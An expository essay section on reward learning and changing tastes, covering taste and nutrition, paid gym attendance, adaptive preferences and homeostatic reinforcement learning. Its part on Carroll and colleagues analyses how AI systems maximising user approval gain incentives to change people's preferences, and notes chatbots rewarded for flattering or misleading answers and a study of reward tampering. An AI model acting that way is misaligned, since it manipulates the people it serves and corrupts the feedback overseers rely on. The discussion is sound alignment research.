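The proposal is meant to explain a distinction that the neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues draw between "liking" and "wanting". Liking is the pleasure a food gives, which researchers measure in animals from the animals' facial reactions. Wanting is the food's power to make the animal pursue it. Liking depends on brain systems that respond to opioids, while wanting depends on the dopamine system. People with an addiction, for instance, can intensely want a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure. In Dayan's account, liking supplies the potential Φ and the gut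 supplies the reward.

Dayan simulated an animal that finds food on 30% of occasions and receives a digestive reward of 1 ten steps later. Because he did not discount later rewards, the correct value of the starting situation is 0.3. The simulated animal learned this value slowly without hints and much faster when the taste gave a potential of 1 until digestion was complete. In another version, the potential faded steadily, as though the taste system could not hold its prediction long enough, and the digestive reward was spread over five steps. The learned value rose quickly, dipped between roughly the 200th and 400th trials, and then recovered.

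Another simulation pitted taste against nutrition.

| Flavour | Potential from taste | Reward from digestion | Course of learned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet but empty | 2 | 0 | Rises quickly, then falls to 0 |
| Nutritious but not sweet | 0 | 2 | Rises slowly to the highest level |
| Moderately sweet and nutritious | 1 | 1 | Rises quickly and stays there |

In the simulation, the animal stops valuing the sweet but non-nutritious food, even though it tastes as pleasant as before. As far as Dayan knows, nobody has run this experiment on real animals, so the curves are predictions. In some related experiments, an animal licks one liquid while a tube delivers another directly to its stomach, which separates taste from nutrition. These studies suggest that what the gut detects strongly influences how much animals go on to consume. Another study found that sugar and the calorie-free sweetener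 sucralose released the same amount of dopamine in one part of the brain, the ventral striatum, as Dayan would expect if sweetness produced an early prediction of reward.

Fructose fits this account less well. It can taste sweeter than glucose and is useful to the body, yet it seems to produce little wanting after it reaches the gut. Researchers disagree about which dopamine pathways carry which signal. The hint also has to last until digestion is complete and stay attached to the right food, which Dayan himself describes as hard.

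If Dayan is right, sweetness misleads animals less than the usual evolutionary story about sugar suggests, at least when the food is sweet but has no nutritional value. He calls liking "a loan" that later signals have to repay. But those signals measure nutrition over minutes or hours, not health over years. Because sugar contains energy, signals from the gut would reinforce the liking for its taste, and the damage from years of eating too much would come far too late to correct it. So the mechanism could teach an animal to ignore an artificial sweetener but still leave it eating too much sugar.

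A mistaken early estimate can also keep an agent from getting the experience that would correct it. Dayan notes that animals come to dislike a food if they fall ill after eating it, even when the food was not the cause. This change in taste also limits learning about consequences, because an animal that avoids the food will not discover that it was harmless.

### Paying people to try exercise

Someone who never exercises might be like the agent that never tried exercise again, in which case a temporary payment could have a lasting effect. In the version where the treat is worth 1.4, suppose somebody pays the agent 5 for each session of exercise. The agent's estimate of the value of exercise rises towards 7.6. When the payments stop, the estimate falls back towards 2.6 but stays above the treat's value, so the agent keeps exercising. This works only if exercise is worth more to the agent than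 the alternative and the agent did not already know that.

Charness and Gneezy (2009), in *Incentives to Exercise*, tested payments for gym attendance on university students. Everyone in the first study, at the University of Chicago, received a handout on the benefits of exercise. Forty students were the control group. The other 80 got $25 for going to the gym once within a week, and half of these then got another $100 for going eight more times in the next four weeks. The second study, at the University of California, San Diego, recruited 168 participants, of whom 156 completed it. It paid all participants $175 for attending three meetings, but one group also had to visit the gym once in a month and another had to visit eight times. Offering every group the same amount ruled out extra money as the reason some students exercised more.

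| Average gym visits per week | No required visits | One required visit | Eight required visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, before | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Chicago, after | 0.56 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| San Diego, before | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| San Diego, after | 1.10 | 0.87 | 1.46 |

The "after" figures cover the seven weeks following the intervention in Chicago and the thirteen weeks following it in San Diego. The students who had to go eight times gained about two-thirds of a visit per week relative to the control group in both studies. Charness and Gneezy found no significant decline over the follow-up period, but both studies ended with the academic year, so nobody knows how many of these students were still going a year later.

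The whole gain came from students who had previously gone less than once a week. In the groups with eight required visits, their attendance rose by 0.98 visits per week in Chicago and 1.20 in San Diego, while attendance among students who already went regularly fell slightly, by 0.07 and 0.20. One would expect this if the regulars already knew what exercise was worth to them. Charness and Gneezy suggest that an outside incentive may have weakened the regulars' own motivation, which could also explain the decline in San Diego.

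A single required visit had very little effect. If the main obstacle had been finding the gym and learning how to use it, one visit should have removed most of it. Similarly, in the Q-learning example, the first session only lowers the estimated value of exercise, and the estimate begins to reflect the benefit from the second session. But attendance records can't show that the students learned about consequences. Charness and Gneezy interpret the results as habit formation in the economists' sense, where past exercise makes present exercise more rewarding. The students may also have found visits less tiring as they became fitter.

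There was some evidence of better health. Over 20 weeks in San Diego, students with eight required visits lost an average of 0.34 kg, while the control group gained 0.57 kg. Their body fat fell by 0.78 percentage points, while the control group's rose by 1.41. Part of the difference therefore came from the control group getting worse. The scales that measured body fat were also imprecise, and blood pressure did not clearly improve.

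A much larger experiment had shorter-lived effects. Katherine Milkman and colleagues' "megastudy", published in *Nature* in 2021, tested many interventions at once on the same population. They randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to a control group or to one of 53 four-week programmes, which used various mixtures of messages and small rewards. Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, reports that 24 of the programmes had a statistically significant effect, adding 0.14 to 0.40 weekly visits to the control group's average of 1.48, an increase of 9% to 27%. The most effective programme rewarded people for returning to the gym after a missed workout. But only 8% of the programmes, or about four, had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended, according to a press release in Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?*.

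The difference from the student experiments is smaller than it looks. The members had already joined a gym and then signed up for a programme to build an exercise habit. The control group averaged 1.48 visits per week, which would have made its average member one of Charness and Gneezy's regulars, whose attendance did not rise either. The rewards were also much smaller. One of the more generous programmes paid the equivalent of $1.79 for a planned visit, while the Chicago students earned $100 for eight visits.

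Collins adds that most programmes had fewer than 1,000 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 0.32 visits per week with 90% probability. A lasting gain as large as the students' would probably have shown up, but a small one could easily have been missed. Other trials of temporary payments for exercise have mostly found modest effects, and some have found none. So the evidence that a month of paid visits can change behaviour for months afterwards comes mainly from students who had rarely gone to the gym before, not from people who had already tried it and decided how often to go.

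## Learning that changes tastes themselves

The students whom Charness and Gneezy paid to go to the gym may have learned what exercise does for them, or they may have come to like it. In *Coping with Complexity* (1984), Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod argued that a change in tastes can itself be useful. If an agent does too little of something because of a false belief that experience doesn't correct, a growing taste for that activity can make up part of the shortfall.

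### A belief that experience confirms

Cohen and Axelrod imagine a factory manager who divides a fixed number of labour hours between production and maintenance. Long-run success here is the factory's output. If x is the number of hours spent on production, output is

y = −x² + bx + c.

Output rises with x at first and then falls as the machines go without maintenance. The constant c is negative and stands for pilferage, a fixed loss that doesn't depend on how long people work. The manager doesn't know about the theft. She believes that output is

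ŷ = −x² + b̂x,

where the hats mark her own estimates. After each round she picks the b̂ that makes this formula fit the latest output, which is b̂ = y/x + x. She then chooses the hours that maximise expected output, x = b̂/2.

Suppose b is 10 and c is −8. The best choice is 5 hours, which gives an output of 17. But the manager's estimate b̂ is 10 − 8/x, so her next choice is always 5 − 4/x. From any start above 1 hour, her choices approach 4 hours, where output is 16. There b̂ is 8 and her formula predicts −16 + 32 = 16, which matches the actual output, so she sees her false belief confirmed every day.

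Occasional experiments don't move her away from 4 hours for good, although they would move a Q-learner. If she tries 5 hours, she expects 15 units of output and gets 17, which is more than she ever gets at 4 hours. But under her formula, this result implies that b̂ is 8.4, so she chooses 4.2 hours next and then drifts back to 4. She uses the formula's only adjustable number to match the level of output, but the best choice depends on how much output another hour would add. At 4 hours, she thinks a little more work would add nothing, when it would add output at a rate of 2 units per hour.

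### How surprise changes the taste

Now suppose the manager can also like production work for its own sake. Let w be the utility she gets from each hour of it, so that her total utility is U = y + wx and the choice she believes is best is x = (b̂ + w)/2. If w is 0, she chooses as before. If w is 1.6, she chooses the ideal 5 hours, but she can't calculate that value of w because she doesn't know about the theft.

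Cohen and Axelrod let surprise adjust w. The surprise D is the utility she gets minus the utility she expected. Since wx appears in both, D is just the difference between actual and expected output. The rule is

w_{t+1} = w_t + [(x_t − x_{t−1}) / |x_t|] × (D_t / x_t).

She comes to like production work more if she has just worked more and the result is better than expected, or if she has just worked less and the result is worse than expected. In the other two cases she comes to like it less.

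Suppose she starts at 7 hours with no taste for the work.

| Round | Hours | Expected output | Actual output | Surprise | New taste w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none yet | 13 | none yet | 0 |
| 2 | 4.43 | 19.61 | 16.67 | −2.94 | 0.385 |
| 3 | 4.29 | 16.75 | 16.50 | −0.25 | 0.387 |
| Limit | 4.25 | 16.44 | 16.44 | 0 | 0.387 |

In round 2 she has cut her hours sharply. The fixed loss is spread over fewer hours, so output disappoints her, and under the rule this disappointment makes her like production. She settles at about 4.25 hours with an output of 16.44, recovering 44% of what the manager with fixed tastes loses.

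Although her choice depends on the sum b̂ + w, the taste w differs from a correction to her belief b̂ because it lets her work longer without making her predictions wrong. At 4.25 hours, b̂ is about 8.12, which predicts her output correctly. If she moved w into her belief, b̂ would be 8.51 and she would wrongly expect an output of 18.09.

The idea goes back to a checkers program that the computer scientist Arthur Samuel described in 1959. The program scored a position by adding up features, such as how freely its pieces could move, each multiplied by a weight. It looked several moves ahead and compared this score with the score of the positions it could reach. If looking ahead gave a better score, the program raised the weights of features that counted in its favour and lowered the weights of those that counted against it. The program could thus learn to pursue mobility, even though mobility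 doesn't itself win a game under the rules of checkers. Samuel fixed the weight on being ahead in pieces, which tied the other weights to something close to winning. Output has the same role in the manager's utility, where its weight stays at 1 when w changes.

Cohen and Axelrod think a useful rule has to respond to surprise, so that tastes stop changing when events go as expected. It also has to be sensitive to context. A disappointing day has opposite meanings for a manager who has just cut her hours and one who has just extended them, and the term x_t − x_{t−1} distinguishes the two cases. Finally, the rule needs drag, a limit on how far one surprise can move a taste.

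The divisions by x_t damp the manager's adjustments in the factory. Without them, a manager who starts at 7 hours would next work 4.43 hours, then 7.88, 19 and 82. Each increase brings a pleasant surprise, which strengthens her taste for the work and leads to a larger increase. At 19 hours her output is −179, but she expected −190, so she comes to like the work even more. Cohen and Axelrod compare such runaway tastes to addiction, or to phobia when the growing taste is a dislike.

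### When the changed taste helps

The size of the gain depends on where the manager starts. If the manager's tastes are fixed, every starting point in this table leads to 4 hours and an output of 16.

| Starting hours | Final hours with changing tastes | Final output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.39 | 16.63 |
| 3 | 4.07 | 16.13 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| 5 | 4.04 | 16.08 |
| 7 | 4.25 | 16.44 |
| 9 | 4.54 | 16.79 |

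A manager who happens to start at the ideal 5 hours gains very little. She moves only a short way to her resting point, so nothing surprises her much. In this factory, with both estimates written out, the change in w simplifies to

|c| × (x_t − x_{t−1})² / (x_t² x_{t−1}),

so large moves count for far more than small ones.

The manager produces more with changing tastes than with fixed ones if she starts anywhere between 1 and about 17.6 hours, except at exactly 4. Starts above about 9 hours are hardly realistic, since output there is negative. Beyond 17.6, the first surprise is so large that she ends up working more than 6 hours and produces less than she would with fixed tastes. Cohen and Axelrod also found that changing tastes had an advantage over a wide range of starting values, and that the outcome depended on the size of the theft relative to the starting hours.

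The gain is modest here, because even perfect hours would add only 1 unit to 16. It can be much larger if the theft is worse. For example, if c is −13, the factory could still produce 12 units at 5 hours, but the manager with fixed tastes has no point at which she would settle. Starting from 7 hours, she keeps cutting production in response to poor results, and by the sixteenth round her formula gives negative hours. The manager with changing tastes gets a w of about 0.97 and settles at 3.75 hours, with an output of 10.4.

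The rule can also help with other mistakes. If the factory receives a fixed bonus that the manager doesn't know about, she works too long, and each surprise lowers w, as it should. The same is true if the theft grows with the square of the hours. If the theft is proportional to the hours, her formula absorbs it into b̂, so she makes no lasting mistake and her tastes don't change.

But in the original factory, the rule never lowers w, even when w is already too high. If outside events kept pushing the manager's hours back and forth between 4 and 6, w would rise by about 0.56 on each round trip and reach 3.33 after six. If the disturbances then stopped, she would settle at 6 hours and an output of 16, no better than with fixed tastes. Any further round trips would make her worse off. The rule's success therefore depends on an environment stable enough for surprises to die out.

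Improving the manager's beliefs would also work better than changing her tastes. If she merely suspected a fixed loss, she could work out both b and c from her first two rounds and go straight to 5 hours. The case for changing tastes therefore depends on mistakes that an agent hasn't thought of. Such mistakes are probably common outside simplified examples, but we can't conclude from one invented factory that people's tastes change in a way that corrects them.

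### Tastes that never settle

Tastes can also respond to consumption itself, whether or not it turned out better than expected. Day's *On Endogenous Preferences and Adaptive Economizing* studies a consumer who divides an income m between two goods, x and y. If both goods cost 1 and utility is xᵃy¹⁻ᵃ, the consumer spends a share a of income on x, so a measures the strength of the taste for x.

In the simplest version, each period's consumption sets the next period's taste, with a equal to αx up to a maximum of 1. Suppose α is 0.12, income is 10 and the consumer starts with 3 units of x. They buy 3.6 units next, then 4.32, and by the seventh step they spend everything on x. With an income of 8, the same consumer would buy a little less each time and end up with almost none, so a difference in income alone can produce opposite tastes.

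Day points out that each step looks like an improvement by the consumer's preferences at the time. By the original preferences, with a = 0.3, the result is as bad as possible, because utility is 0 whenever the consumer has no y. A series of changes that the agent welcomes one by one can therefore lead to an outcome it would have rejected at the start.

Day keeps the term "habit formation" for tastes that settle in this way. He also considers "preference reversal", in which a moderate amount of x strengthens the taste for it and a large amount weakens it. If a = αx(m − x), the taste grows with consumption until x takes half of income and then shrinks. The consumer's next purchase is

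x_{t+1} = αm × x_t(m − x_t),

and its long-run behaviour depends on αm². Suppose α is 0.039.

| Income | αm² | Consumption of x |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.91 | Settles at 3.34 |
| 9 | 3.16 | Alternates between 4.77 and 7.08 |
| 10 | 3.90 | From 5, goes to 9.75, 0.95, 3.36, 8.69, 4.43, 9.62 and so on, with no regular pattern |

According to Day, erratic behaviour becomes possible once αm² exceeds about 3.57, and many other rules with a strong enough reversal give the same result. He suggests that a variant could explain irregular drinking binges. In these examples, prices, income and everything else outside the consumer stay the same, and each purchase is the best one by current tastes.

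Fluctuating preferences need not be a failure. Day describes someone who prefers skiing after a seaside holiday and the seaside after skiing. If this person foresees how each holiday will affect their preferences, their best plan is to alternate. When preferences change erratically, foresight helps much less, because small errors in predicting them soon become large. Day concludes that people can plan around changes in their own preferences only for a few important choices, where the effect is strong and fairly easy to learn.

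The manager's tastes settle because her surprises get smaller as her hours stop changing. Day's consumer has no similar mechanism to settle their tastes, so the factory result shouldn't be generalised to every agent whose tastes respond to experience.

### Which tastes should judge the change

An agent whose tastes change will usually approve of the choices the new tastes lead to. If w rose to 6, the manager would settle at 7.46 hours and an output of 10.93, and the factory would be doing much worse. But she would rate this at 55.7, compared with 40 for her old 4 hours, because she would now love production work.

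Cohen and Axelrod therefore ask whether the outcome is better by both the old utility and the new one. The manager who started at 7 hours passes this test. Her old utility was output alone, which rises from 16 to 16.44. Her new utility, with w at 0.387, is 18.09, compared with 17.55 at 4 hours. The manager with a w of 6 fails the test by her old utility, and so does Day's consumer who ends up buying only x.

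The runner who comes to enjoy exercise also passes the test, at least if the old utility includes later rewards. Exercise already had a higher learned value than the treat, and the new tastes widen the gap. But an agent that cares only about immediate reward starts out preferring the treat. For that agent, the change would fail the test however much it improved the agent's health, because the test is based on the agent's existing values, including bad ones.

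A different worry is that people may merely come to like what they are stuck with. The philosopher Jon Elster called this "sour grapes", after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Suppose the fox valued the grapes at 10 and going without them at 0. If he now values the grapes at −1, he feels better about going without, but by his old utility he has gained nothing. The change fails the two-utility test if the test requires a gain by the old utility, and passes if it requires only that there be no loss. But if somebody later lowers the branch, the fox will leave the grapes alone, and by his old utility he will have given up 10.

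The manager's new taste, unlike the fox's, changes what she does. She works longer, and output, which she cared about all along, goes up. The fox does what he would have done anyway and only feels differently about it. An observer could find out which kind of change had taken place by lowering the branch, much as the imaginary pill separates a change of taste from learning about consequences.

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker gives a more favourable account of adaptive preferences, which shift towards what a person already has. He argues that they have survival value because people who have them are harder to exploit. Someone with the opposite tendency might always value what they lack at 1 more than what they own. A trader could charge them 0.50 to swap a red cup for a blue one and then another 0.50 to swap it back. After ten swaps they would have the red cup again and be 5 poorer.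 Someone who prefers whatever they already own would refuse the first swap.

This is a good argument against preferences that run in circles, but it doesn't defend every adaptive preference. Day thinks the wish for variety is too widespread for a theory of choice to rule out, and a person who pays to alternate between the mountains and the sea gets two kinds of holiday for the money. Someone with adaptive preferences can also be exploited in another way. Anyone who controls their experiences has some control over what they will want, so they may resist the trader but still learn to be content with whatever an employer or a government allows them.

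### When an AI system can change the tastes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of control. Standard methods for making AI systems serve people assume that each person has one fixed reward function. The paper instead lets the reward function depend on the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which can include beliefs and moods as well as tastes. The system's actions can change θ, and a person may score the same action differently in different states, so the designer has to decide which state's scores count.

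One example is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, in which case she stays tired or becomes tired again.

| Diana's state when judging | Trainer does nothing | Trainer nudges |
|---|---|---|
| Tired | +10 | −100 |
| Energised | −100 | +100 |

Whether tired or energised, Diana would apply her current scores to every occasion. When she is tired, she doesn't want nudges even for times when she will be energised, and when she is energised, she wants them even for times when she will be tired.

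Suppose the trainer adds up the reward that Diana feels at each step. A policy of always nudging gives −100 on the first step, when she is still tired, and +100 on every step after that. Over H steps the total is 100(H − 2), compared with 10H for doing nothing. Nudging wins when

100(H − 2) > 10H,

which is true for three steps or more. If the trainer instead lets the final Diana judge the whole period, nudging wins even when there is only one step, because the nudge produces the Diana who approves of it. If the initial Diana judges everything, nudging scores −100H and the trainer should do nothing.

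These are three of the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare. Three more examples show their weaknesses. Bob would become a conspiracy theorist if a system showed him conspiracy theories, and would then be glad he had. Derek wants to be a poet, but if an assistant encouraged him to become one, he would hate the life. A recommender can show clickbait, which attracts a reader now but makes them trust its recommendations less later.

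| Notion of alignment | What the system maximises | Choice for a tired Diana | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step as the person judges it at the time | Nudge, given three or more steps | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | Every step as the person judges it at the end | Nudge | Rewards any influence that wins approval afterwards |
| Initial reward | Every step as the person judged it at the start | Do nothing | Makes Derek a miserable poet, and keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
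| Natural shifts reward | Each step as the person would have judged it without the system | Do nothing | Also makes Derek a poet, and cannot aim for better preferences than he would have developed alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, with no influence on preferences allowed | Do nothing | Rules out helpful influence along with the harmful kind |
| Myopic reward | Only the next step, as the person judges it now | Do nothing | Chooses clickbait |
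| Privileged reward | Every step by one reward function that the designer has selected | Depends on the selection | Requires the designer to know which preferences are right, and can still produce a person who rejects them |
| ParetoUD | A policy that no reachable reward function rates below inaction, and that cannot be improved for one without harming another | Do nothing | Often leaves inaction as the only choice |

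ParetoUD is close to Cohen and Axelrod's test, but it uses every set of preferences the person could reach, while theirs uses only the old and the new. The factory manager would pass ParetoUD because her move from 4 to 4.25 hours raises output, and any liking for production between 0 and 0.387 only adds to the gain. Diana fails because the preferences in her two states are completely opposed. So the test works well when a change of taste helps the agent get something it already wanted, but it offers little guidance when the old and new preferences conflict.

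Bob's example has the same numbers as Diana's. The natural Bob gives +10 to being left alone and −100 to being influenced, while the influenced Bob gives them −100 and +100. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would not want the system to influence Bob. If they are right about both, no rule that uses only the rewards and how they change can choose correctly in both cases. Carroll and colleagues are unsure about Diana, because her energised state may represent her better self, but the trainer could also be overriding a reasonable wish to be left in peace.

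A defender of real-time reward could reply that the scores are wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist would be a disaster, the natural Bob should score it much lower than −100, low enough to outweigh all the later approval. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could raise his own scores in response, and the two could keep adjusting their scores this way forever. The defender's reply also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both of them, a strong assumption that is always needed to add up rewards across a change of tastes.

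A longer horizon doesn't settle the matter either. It can teach a recommender that clickbait drives readers away, which Carroll and colleagues say was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. But it also gives a system time to make up the reward it initially loses by changing someone's preferences, as with the trainer's first −100. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a class of simple cases, a system that maximises real-time reward will change a person's preferences if the horizon is long enough and the changed person would give it a higher average reward.

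Existing systems may already have such incentives. Carroll and colleagues liken the clicks that a recommender maximises over time to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They liken the human ratings usually used to train chatbots to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Both comparisons are simplified. The paper's small, invented examples show that each notion can fail, but they don't show how often real systems change people's preferences for the worse.

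The model also can't directly represent a preference about being influenced. Diana may have hired the trainer on an energetic morning because she knew she would refuse to exercise in the evening. That would be a good reason to nudge her, and one that Bob never gave anyone, but the rewards in the example leave it out.

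## Satiation and rewards that depend on need

Diana wants to exercise when she is energised but not when she is tired, although she has learned nothing in between. Hunger changes preferences in a similar way. An agent ranks a meal near the top of its preferences when hungry and near the bottom when full, so the immediate reward of eating must depend partly on the state of the body.

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) presents a theory of learning in which reward depends on need. Homeostasis is how living things keep quantities such as body temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Long-run success here means keeping these quantities within those limits, but where that differs from good health over many years, health is the standard.

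### Reward as a reduction in drive

The theory describes the agent's internal state as a list of quantities, H = (h₁, h₂, …), each with an ideal level. The drive D(H) measures how far the state is from the ideal one. It is 0 at the ideal and grows with distance in either direction. If an activity changes the internal state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K).

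Suppose food is an agent's only need, its drive is the square of its food deficit, and each meal reduces the deficit by 2 units. The agent starts with a deficit of 6 units.

| Meal | Deficit before and after | Drive before and after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 → 4 | 36 → 16 | 20 |
| Second | 4 → 2 | 16 → 4 | 12 |
| Third | 2 → 0 | 4 → 0 | 4 |
| Fourth | 0 → −2 | 0 → 4 | −4 |

If playing always gives a reward of 10, the agent prefers the first two meals to playing, but prefers playing to the third. Its preference reverses even though it has learned nothing new about either activity.

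This agent stops eating while it is still 2 units short. With a deficit of d, a meal gives d² − (d − 2)² = 4d − 4, which is more than 10 only if d is above 3.5. If the deficit grows slowly and the agent can always play, it will eat whenever its deficit passes 3.5, bring the deficit down to about 1.5, and never reach its ideal level. In this example the need returns by itself. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (Laurencon, Ségerie and Lussange, 2021) also has needs that return by themselves, because it extends the theory to continuous time and gives the agent a body that needs constant upkeep.

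One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. Suppose the drive is the straight-line distance from the ideal state, and the agent is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. Its drive is 5, and a meal that removes all of its hunger lowers the drive to 4, so the reward is 1. The same meal would give a reward of 3 if the agent were not thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin cite experiments that fit this pattern, in which hunger inhibited sexual behaviour and a lack of calcium reduced the appetite for phosphorus.

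The theory also predicts some caution. If drive is the square of the deficit and the deficit is 4, a guaranteed 2 units of food gives a reward of 12, while an even chance of 4 units or nothing gives 8 on average.

### Why seeking reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises its discounted reward also minimises its discounted distance from the ideal state. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step, and suppose the agent eventually reaches its ideal state. With a discount factor γ, its rewards add up to

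(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, so if γ is below 1, it gets the most reward by minimizing the last bracket, the discounted sum of its drives.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent from the example has nothing to do but eat. If it eats three meals immediately, its discounted rewards add up to 34.04. If it first goes hungry until its deficit is 8, and then eats four meals, its first reward is −28 and its discounted total is 24.77. Without discounting, both plans give exactly 36, because the second agent gets back everything it lost by going hungry. An agent with a discount factor of 1 would therefore have no reason to avoid even a life-threatening detour, provided that it survived and ended in the same state.

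Keramati and Gutkin present this as a reason why animals should discount future rewards, but the argument depends on defining reward as a change in drive. If the agent instead received −D after every step, the first plan would give −20 and the second −120, and the agent would prefer the first without discounting. So the proof shows that an agent with this kind of reward needs to discount to keep its body stable, but not why animals would have this kind of reward.

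Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, connect homeostatic reward to reward shaping. If a designer sets the potential of each state at −D, the shaping hint for moving from H to H′ is D(H) − γD(H′). The homeostatic reward is this hint minus (1 − γ)D(H′). The hint cannot change which behaviour is best, so the incentive to stay stable comes entirely from the second term, which is 0 when γ is 1.

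The theorem holds for any discount factor below 1, but a very impatient agent mostly minimises the deviations that come soon. In *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression*, Uchida, Hikida and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that could eat a small meal at the foot of a mountain or spend energy climbing to a large meal at the top. Agents with a low discount factor spent more time near the bottom eating small meals. A patient agent can accept a temporary deviation. Yoshida and colleagues give the example of a fever, which takes body temperature away from its ideal level but helps the immune system return to normal.

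The theorem also says nothing about harm that the drive does not register, such as slow damage to the arteries from years of treats.

### Acting before the need arises

Hull's theory that all reward comes from relieving bodily needs could not easily explain why animals act before they need anything, or why some even move away from their ideal state on purpose. In a 1980 experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, rats received a daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day, the cue came without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm up before the injection.

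This makes sense if the agent adds up rewards over time. Suppose alcohol lowers temperature by 2 units, the drive is the squared deviation from the ideal temperature, and the body recovers fully on the following step. A rat that does nothing gets rewards of 0, −4 and 4. A rat that first warms up by 1 unit gets −1, 0 and 1. The middle reward is 0 because alcohol takes its temperature from 1 unit above the ideal to 1 unit below. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total discounted reward is −0.36 for doing nothing and −0.19 for warming up. The rat accepts a small discomfort now because it prevents a larger one later, just as an agent accepts the −1 reward for exercise.

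Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned the warming response and, like the rats, overheated when the alcohol didn't come. But the researchers had given them the response as one of two possible actions, so the simulation shows that the theory can produce this behaviour, not that rats learn it this way. The theory also predicts that animals can learn voluntary precautions, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold, and checking this would be a stronger test.

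Rewards based on drive also help with the problem of learning about fatal activities. In another simulation, an agent with no initial knowledge began 30 units from its ideal level and could move one unit up or down at a time. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the ideal. Each step in the wrong direction was unpleasant, and a long series of wrong steps was unlikely, so the agent turned back well before it reached a dangerous state. This protection depends on danger approaching gradually, so it would not help against a poison that kills with the first mouthful.

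### Taste, nutrition and overeating

Keramati and Gutkin, like Dayan, suppose that taste gives an early estimate of a food's effect on the internal state, H. The reward is D(H) − D(H + K̂), where K̂ is the estimated effect, but H changes by the real effect, K.

They use this to explain a 1969 experiment on thirsty animals that had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working. Pecking a new yellow key delivered water to the mouths of one group and directly into the stomachs of another. The first group pecked the yellow key more and more, then lost interest as they became less thirsty. The second group never pecked it much. When the experimenters divided the water between the two routes, when the animals stopped depended only on the total amount. The animals seemed to need to taste water to find it rewarding, but not to be satiated by it.

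However, the mouth is probably not the only source of reward. Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which mice learned to prefer certain fluids because they rehydrated them better. The study separated the effects of drinking from those of taste.

A wrong estimate can prevent satiation. Suppose an agent with a deficit of 6 eats something sweet that tastes like 2 units of food but contains none. It gets a reward of 20, its deficit stays at 6, and the next portion gives 20 again. The agent will stop eating only if it learns that K̂ is wrong or if its liking for the taste fades for some other reason.

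Real food can also lead to overeating, particularly if it is full of fat, sugar or salt. To explain this, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus T for very palatable food that does not depend on need:

r = D(H) − D(H + K) + T.

If T is 8 in the original example, successive meals give 28, 20, 12, 4 and −4. The agent now eats a fourth meal and ends up 2 units above its ideal level. Ordinary food would give exactly the same rewards if the agent's ideal level were 2 units higher, or if the agent were 2 units hungrier. With a squared drive, the bonus always shifts the effective ideal level by T/(2K), which here is 8/4 = 2.

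In simulations, agents with access only to the palatable food ate more in total and settled above the ideal level. Agents with access to both foods preferred the palatable one and also settled above the ideal level. These results are unsurprising, since the agent receives T for eating whether or not it needs food. Better support comes from studies that Keramati and Gutkin cite, in which drugs acting on dopamine or opioid receptors increased eating, in some cases long after energy needs were met. The formula also predicts, less obviously, that if two foods are equally palatable and one is twice as nutritious per portion, the more nutritious one should shift the effective ideal level only half as far.

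Yoshida and colleagues review work on simulated agents that had no separate term for pleasure. Rewarded only for maintaining their internal states, the agents learned to move their whole bodies in search of food, and a later study extended the approach to a real robot. Such a machine pursues anything else only as a means of reducing its drives. Adding T would give it a pleasure apart from need, and under the same formula it would overshoot in the same way. A machine that can be satiated can still meet its needs in ways its designer never intended. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies one of these, reward tampering.

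### Satiation on treats and on exercise

Suppose successive treats in one afternoon give immediate rewards of 5, 3, 1 and −1, and each still leads to a later reward of −8 from illness, which the agent knows nothing about. The agent eats three and stops, because a fourth would be less pleasant than doing nothing. If treats always gave 5, it might have eaten ten. Satiation has reduced the later harm from −80 to −24 without any learning about illness, but it has not given the agent a lasting preference for exercise.

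Satiation also reduces the appeal of activities that are good for the agent. Redden (2015), in *Desire over Time*, points out that a salad every lunchtime or five gym visits a week may be enjoyable at first, but that enjoyment fades and people become less likely to continue. He uses "satiation" for any drop in enjoyment with repetition, so some of this is habituation.

Learning about consequences can keep an agent exercising when exercise stops being enjoyable. An agent that exercises only for pleasure will stop when the immediate reward falls below 0. An agent that has also learned about the later +4, which is worth 3.6 to it now, will continue until the immediate reward falls below −3.6. Satiation on treats, by contrast, makes an agent want fewer of them even if it hasn't learned their consequences.

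Satiation limits how many treats people eat less than it seems to, because people can tire of one food and still want another, as when someone who has had enough cake may still want crisps. In the usual experiment, people taste and rate several foods, eat one of them until they have had enough, and then rate them all again. Their liking falls much more for the food they ate than for the others. Redden cites a study in which adding variety to a four-course meal increased the amount people ate by more than 40%.

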